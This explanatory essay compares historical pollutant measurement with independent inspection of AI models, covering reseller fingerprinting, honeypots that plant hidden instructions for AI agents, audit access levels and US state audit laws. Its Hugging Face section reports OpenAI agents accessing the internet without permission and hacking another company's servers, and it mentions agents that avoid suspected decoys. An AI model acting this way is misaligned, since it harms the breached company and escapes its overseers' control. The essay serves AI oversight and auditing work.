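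Gao's group had a reference because Meta publishes its weights. With a closed model, the tester has to buy the reference from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind on "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. The researchers compared three resellers' replies with those from the official services, and also used a fingerprinting method meant to identify a model from its answers. At one reseller, both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions, and the fingerprinting results agreed. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested.

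This method can check a reseller but not the developer, because the developer's own service is the standard for comparison. An outsider can still save replies from the developer's model and compare them with later ones to check whether the model has changed without notice. Early replies that nobody saved can't be collected afterwards, just as Rowland could not go back for air samples from 1960.

### Decoy servers

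A honeypot is a decoy server its owner deliberately leaves vulnerable to record whoever attacks it. Reworr (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted one to pick out AI agents from the many human and automated attackers on the internet. The server's text contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. Reworr also used response times to help tell agents from other attackers.

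In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, including eight from potential AI agents. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million could account for all eight. The count could also be too low, because an agent that ignored the instructions would look like any other attacker. The trial dates from 2024, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show how common such attacks are now.

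Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model and software behind an attack, cites work in which attacking agents could skip servers they suspected were decoys. This would make a falling count hard to interpret, the same difficulty that evaluation awareness creates. The paper also notes that two recent decoy systems keep an agent occupied without identifying the model behind it.

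### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder on its real servers after its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several suspicious signals. On 16 July, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion.

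Hugging Face could establish this from its own records. It used AI agents to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. If it had depended entirely on commercial services, their filters could have stopped the investigation.

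Hugging Face could not tell from the logs whose agents they were. It wrote that it didn't know which model was responsible, and that the model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

OpenAI had the missing evidence but hadn't yet made the connection. The table combines Hugging Face's disclosure with three other accounts: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

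| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents using the internet without permission during training |
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity; staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, which it has already contained | Asks Hugging Face whether the breach affects OpenAI |
| 19 July | | An alert about unusual activity on its own systems starts an investigation |
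| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already revoked certain credentials | Realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | | Announces this publicly |

According to Willison, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the traces of their agents' activity and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because the intruder had used them. The credentials were a distinctive marker found in both places, like the lead isotopes that matched Californian snow to petrol. However, only OpenAI could search its logs for this marker, whereas anyone could buy petrol and measure it.

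On 21 July OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fairly describes what happened on its own network, but Hugging Face had detected and publicly reported the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Attributing the breach to those agents took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure and depended on OpenAI investigating, getting in touch and then admitting what it had found. Police or outside investigators might eventually have traced the agents another way.

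A fingerprinting test probably wouldn't have identified the main model behind the intrusion either. OpenAI later said the agents behind most of the intrusion ran on a research model it had never meant to release, so outsiders couldn't have bought its replies to use as a reference. Similarly, Guy and Taves had no PFOS to compare with the compound in their plasma samples.

Outside investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to find out why the agents had behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But OpenAI had requested the analysis and asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's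 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs of late May and 27 June fell outside that period, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report.

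## What would independent instruments for AI systems require?

The pollutant studies relied on eight conditions, which can also serve as requirements for inspecting AI systems. Few of the studies met all eight at the start. Lovelock found CFC-11 before laboratories had a common calibration standard, and Guy and Taves had no PFOS to compare with their compound. These gaps limited what they could conclude.

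| Condition | Example from the pollutant studies | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A sample | Ocean air, polar snow, blood-bank plasma | A model's replies, its activations or a copy of its weights |
| Reference materials | Seawater with an agreed lead content | Models with a planted property |
| Blanks | Artificial ice cores, rabbit serum | The same models without the property |
| Stated error rates | Detection limits | Rates of misses and false alarms on those models |
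| Comparison between laboratories | Exchanged bottles of Pacific seawater | Several teams inspecting the same models without knowing the answers |
| Affordable equipment | Commercial mass spectrometers | Shared computing facilities |
| Freedom to publish | Lovelock's 1973 paper in *Nature* | Contracts and laws that let an inspector report what they find |
| Measurements repeated over years | Fixed air-monitoring stations | Regular tests, with old models kept for comparison |

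### How much of a model an inspector can reach

What an inspector can measure depends on how much of the model they can reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the inspector gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts in, replies out | Standard tests and hand-written attacks |
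| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Probes, automated searches for failures, tests for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or decision that caused it |

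White-box access makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause a failure. If an input consists of 10,000 adjustable numbers, as a small image might, an inspector with black-box access could change each number slightly and see what happens, which takes 10,000 runs. An inspector with the weights can calculate the effect of all 10,000 changes at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. The advantage is smaller for text because words can't be changed by small amounts, but Casper and colleagues list several ways around this.

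Retraining can reveal abilities that a developer has tried to remove. If a model refuses to give dangerous instructions but starts giving them after retraining on a handful of examples, the model probably already contained the knowledge. This matters if someone might steal the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model.

Casper's group also argues that queries can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent, because nobody can try every possible input. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. That is true only if the classifier is good enough, because a probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, as the experiment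 with truth probes showed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the replies show how the system behaves and queries carry less risk for the developer than deeper access. This paper and Casper's both leave room for deeper access and differ mainly in how often they would require it. Google went further in 2021, when it told European legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

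The AuditBench results partly support the black-box side, because the tools that found the most planted behaviours worked only with text. But those tools needed more than an ordinary chat window, so even an inspector who sees no activations needs to query the model in ways most customers can't.

Open-weight models give outsiders full white-box access, though not necessarily the training data or the developer's records. Some findings carry over to closed models. Casper's group notes that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were based on ones that researchers had built using open models. But a hidden objective from one company's training would not appear in another company's model, so nobody can find it by studying a substitute.

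### Proposals for deeper inspection

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
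| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal access, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

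The proposal's example of a level 1 finding is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A level 1 audit can't detect deliberate concealment. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes the other might cheat. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after the proposal appeared in January 2026.

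Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the plan. Still, the paper's cost estimates suggest that money is not the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that.

An audit can also examine the wrong sample. A developer has many models, including internal versions with fewer safeguards, and Brundage's group warns that auditors may inspect the best-behaved one. A product can change even if its model stays the same, for example if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. At level 2, auditors would therefore check statistically that the model they tested is the one customers are using, much as Gao and colleagues did with commercial providers.

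Time is another limit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest period in the paper's classification is more than 20 working days. In less than a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can hardly design new ones for an unexpected result like the stray lead in Patterson's zircons, which took him years to trace.

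### Developers' objections to deeper access

Developers fear theft most. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the product of an expensive training run without the developer's safeguards. Trade secrets can also leak in smaller pieces. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out the model's size and part of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. A dishonest evaluator with access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could use it to plan a cyberattack.

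Developers could let inspectors run experiments on a model without giving them its weights. Inspectors would send a procedure to the developer, whose computers would run it and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access because inspectors can use any white-box method but can't copy the model.

The results themselves can give the weights away, though. A typical step in a model multiplies a list of activations, a, by a table of weights, W, to produce a list of outputs, y:

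**y = W × a**

With a single weight, an input of 2 and an output of 6 reveal that the weight is 3. A whole table works the same way. If the inspector records enough different inputs and the matching outputs, and arranges them as the columns of two tables, A and Y, the weights follow:

**W = Y × A⁻¹**

For a table with 10,000 columns, 10,000 suitably different inputs are enough. Casper's group warns that an inspector given this kind of data might be able to reconstruct the weights, and suggests that somebody should settle disputes over particular requests.

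A limit on the volume of results would make stealing a model's weights much slower. One trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. If the weights can't be compressed much and the developer lets out only 1 gigabyte of results a day, copying them would take about 1,000 days. The limit would not protect small secrets, such as the number of layers in a model, which fits in a single byte.

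Under another proposal, the developer gives inspectors full access to a mock model, on which they write and debug their tests. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model. This works well for planned tests, but an inspector following up an unexpected result may have to repeat this process many times.

Inspectors can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach similarly worked on OpenAI's premises. This arrangement risks letting the developer watch what the inspectors do and learn which tests to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent both this and leaks.

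Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a computer chip, could keep both the model and the test private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. All parties must also be online at the same time, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Casper's group adds that employees may leak more know-how than auditors would, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This is a fair point, but auditors would still add some risk to that already posed by employees. Financial auditors handle comparable secrets under confidentiality agreements, professional standards and conflict-of-interest laws. AI auditors have no established system of this kind.

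Developers also say that supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person, which would help with negotiations but not with building secure systems. Developers' objections are good reasons to control deep access but much weaker reasons to refuse it. They hardly apply to ordinary queries, which developers already sell to the public.

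### Reference models and blanks

AI researchers already have a rough counterpart to reference materials. The 56 models in AuditBench have known planted behaviours, so an inspector can measure how many of those behaviours a method detects. But all 56 are versions of one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. A method that works on Llama may fail on a larger model from another company, just as a chemist's detection limit for DDT in distilled water doesn't hold for river water. Testing a method properly on a closed model would require planting behaviours in copies of that model, which only the developer or an inspector with retraining access can do.

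Published reference models also lose some of their value with use. Once people who build inspection tools know the 14 behaviours, they can adjust their tools, deliberately or not, to find those 14. A standards body could avoid this by keeping some models secret and replacing them regularly. It would also have to check that each model had the planted property, because a model doesn't always learn what its trainers intended.

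Properties that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones, so a method that scores high on planted properties may still miss accidental ones. A low score would still be informative, because a method that misses an easy planted property is unlikely to find a harder accidental one of the same kind.

Blanks are hard to get. The original model, before anyone planted the property, can serve as a blank only for that property, because nobody knows whether it has other hidden properties. Similarly, Hansen could not find human serum free of fluorinated compounds. Researchers could make a second blank by retraining the original for the same length of time on harmless material, which would show whether the method was reacting to the planted property or just to the retraining.

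### Error rates and blind comparisons

An inspector who reports finding nothing should also say how often the method misses something and how often it raises a false alarm. Small tests leave both figures very uncertain. Suppose a team correctly identifies 16 of 20 planted models and raises no false alarms on 20 clean ones:

| | Result | Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
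| Planted models detected | 16 of 20, or 80% | 56% to 94% |
| False alarms on clean models | 0 of 20, or 0% | 0% to 14% |

With a false-alarm rate of 14%, the team would wrongly flag about one clean model in seven. To bring the upper end of the range for this rate down to 1%, it would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

A blind comparison, in which an organiser gives each team the same mixture of planted and clean models and withholds the key, would show whether different teams get the same answers. The teams could also exchange their conversations with the models, as the marine chemists exchanged bottles. If every team finds a property in one team's conversations, that team asked better questions, but if only one team finds the property in everyone's conversations, it has the better analysis.

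Brundage's proposal includes two weaker forms of comparison. At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. This would show whether the developer had reported its results honestly, but it would repeat any flaw in the tests, as the second laboratory may have done in the study of plastic in brains. At level 4, several teams with no shared dependencies would each verify the developer's claims. This is closer to a laboratory comparison, but without a known answer, all the teams could still make the same mistake.

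### Hardware for a trillion-parameter model

Equipment for inspecting large models is expensive but within reach of a university if several groups share it. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up:

**1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes**

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take up 13 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a laboratory would use two servers, with 1,280 gigabytes in total. That leaves 280 gigabytes for activations and other working data. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone would fill 25 chips, and the laboratory would need four servers.

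If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 16 chips cost about $1,150 a day, or $420,000 a year. Twenty groups sharing them would each pay about $21,000 a year. Few groups need a model running all day, so sharing wastes much less chip time than renting separately.

The activations can take up more space than the weights. Suppose the model produces 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token, and each number takes two bytes. One token then produces 2 megabytes of activations, and a million tokens produce 2,000 gigabytes, twice the size of the model. It makes sense to analyse the activations where the model is and send back only the results, even when the weights are public.

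The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service, works this way. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it does so:

1. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with NNsight, an open-source extension of PyTorch, a popular programming library for AI. The experiment might record the activations at one layer or change them and see how the answer changes.
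2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment straight away. It turns it into an "intervention graph", a list of the operations and how they depend on one another.
3. The service runs the graph on a model it already has in memory, which other researchers are using too.

This separates designing an experiment from running the model, so researchers don't have to set up their own copy. The same paper surveys machine-learning research and finds a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. The service hosts open-weight models, so it gives researchers the equipment they need but not permission to study closed models. A developer could offer similar access to a closed model, with limits on what the results may contain.

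Retraining needs far more hardware. A common method for adjusting every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also has to store how each weight is changing. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of 200 H100s. Methods that train only a small set of extra weights need much less and may be enough to bring out a suppressed ability.

### Who may inspect and publish

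Inspectors who want non-public access usually have to negotiate a private contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. They think companies should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, if they follow established practices.

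The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models says that companies that sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, corresponding to three standards mentioned in the code:

| Standard in the code | Suggested access |
|---|---|
| "Best practice" | Black-box access and minimal information |
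| "The state of the art" | Grey-box access and substantial information |
| "More innovative" processes | White-box access and comprehensive information |

This reading is a proposal and doesn't bind anyone. At the lowest level, a company could meet the standard without showing an evaluator any activations. An evaluator would need at least the second level to use a probe or the J-lens.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. From January 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that similar laws in California and New York require no such audits. Illinois's attorney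 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The act also sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). The X Radio, a local news outlet, reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

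Even so, this kind of inspection differs from Lovelock's. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, who checks compliance with the law rather than looking for whatever might be there. A developer could pass even if its model had a hidden property that no rule or safety plan mentioned.

The definition of "deploy" in the same act may help independent testers. Developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, but under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, making a model available to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. Developers can therefore let outsiders test a model before they publish the report.

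California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to give one access. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. Developers may pay the organisations that assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers still have some reason to have an audit. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards counts as evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

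AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. Two provisions of the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would be familiar to a chemist: auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and their reports must describe any important gaps in evidence or access. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A university group that studies an open-weight model for its own research would probably not need to register, because it isn't auditing compliance for somebody else.

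An auditor who hopes to work for a company soon after auditing it has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them only during the audit, though it keeps a 12-month wait for people moving from the company to the auditor if they worked on the matter under review. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions.

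The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that auditors had no objective standards and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. She was right that the standards were missing, but waiting for good ones before starting could delay their development. Marine chemists improved their measurements of trace metals by comparing results while their methods were still poor. The risk Bennett describes is greatest if customers take registration as a sign of quality. The law tries to prevent this by requiring a notice that the state doesn't endorse registered auditors.

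Neither Illinois nor California therefore gives outsiders the right to choose a closed model, inspect it with their own instruments and publish the results. Researchers can already do this with open-weight models, within the licence terms.

### Keeping old models for comparison

A yearly audit would produce a series of measurements, but both the models and the tests will change from year to year. Researchers can separate the two only if they can run a new test on an old model. Suppose a test for deceptive answers gives these results:

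| | 2027 model | 2028 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 test | 12% | Not run |
| 2028 test | 18% | 20% |

Comparing only the two years' results would show a rise from 12% to 20%. But the old model's result on the new test is 18%, so 6 of the 8 percentage points come from the change of test and 2 from the change of model. Testers can separate the two effects only if they can still run the old model. The British scientists in Antarctica avoided this problem by using the same make of instrument for decades, but AI testers can't keep the same test for long, because developers may train new models on old test questions.

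Anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and a trillion-parameter model fits on a single large hard drive. Outsiders can use an old version of a closed model only if the developer keeps it and gives them access. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators need continued access to a model even after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their work. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, but it doesn't require developers to keep the model.
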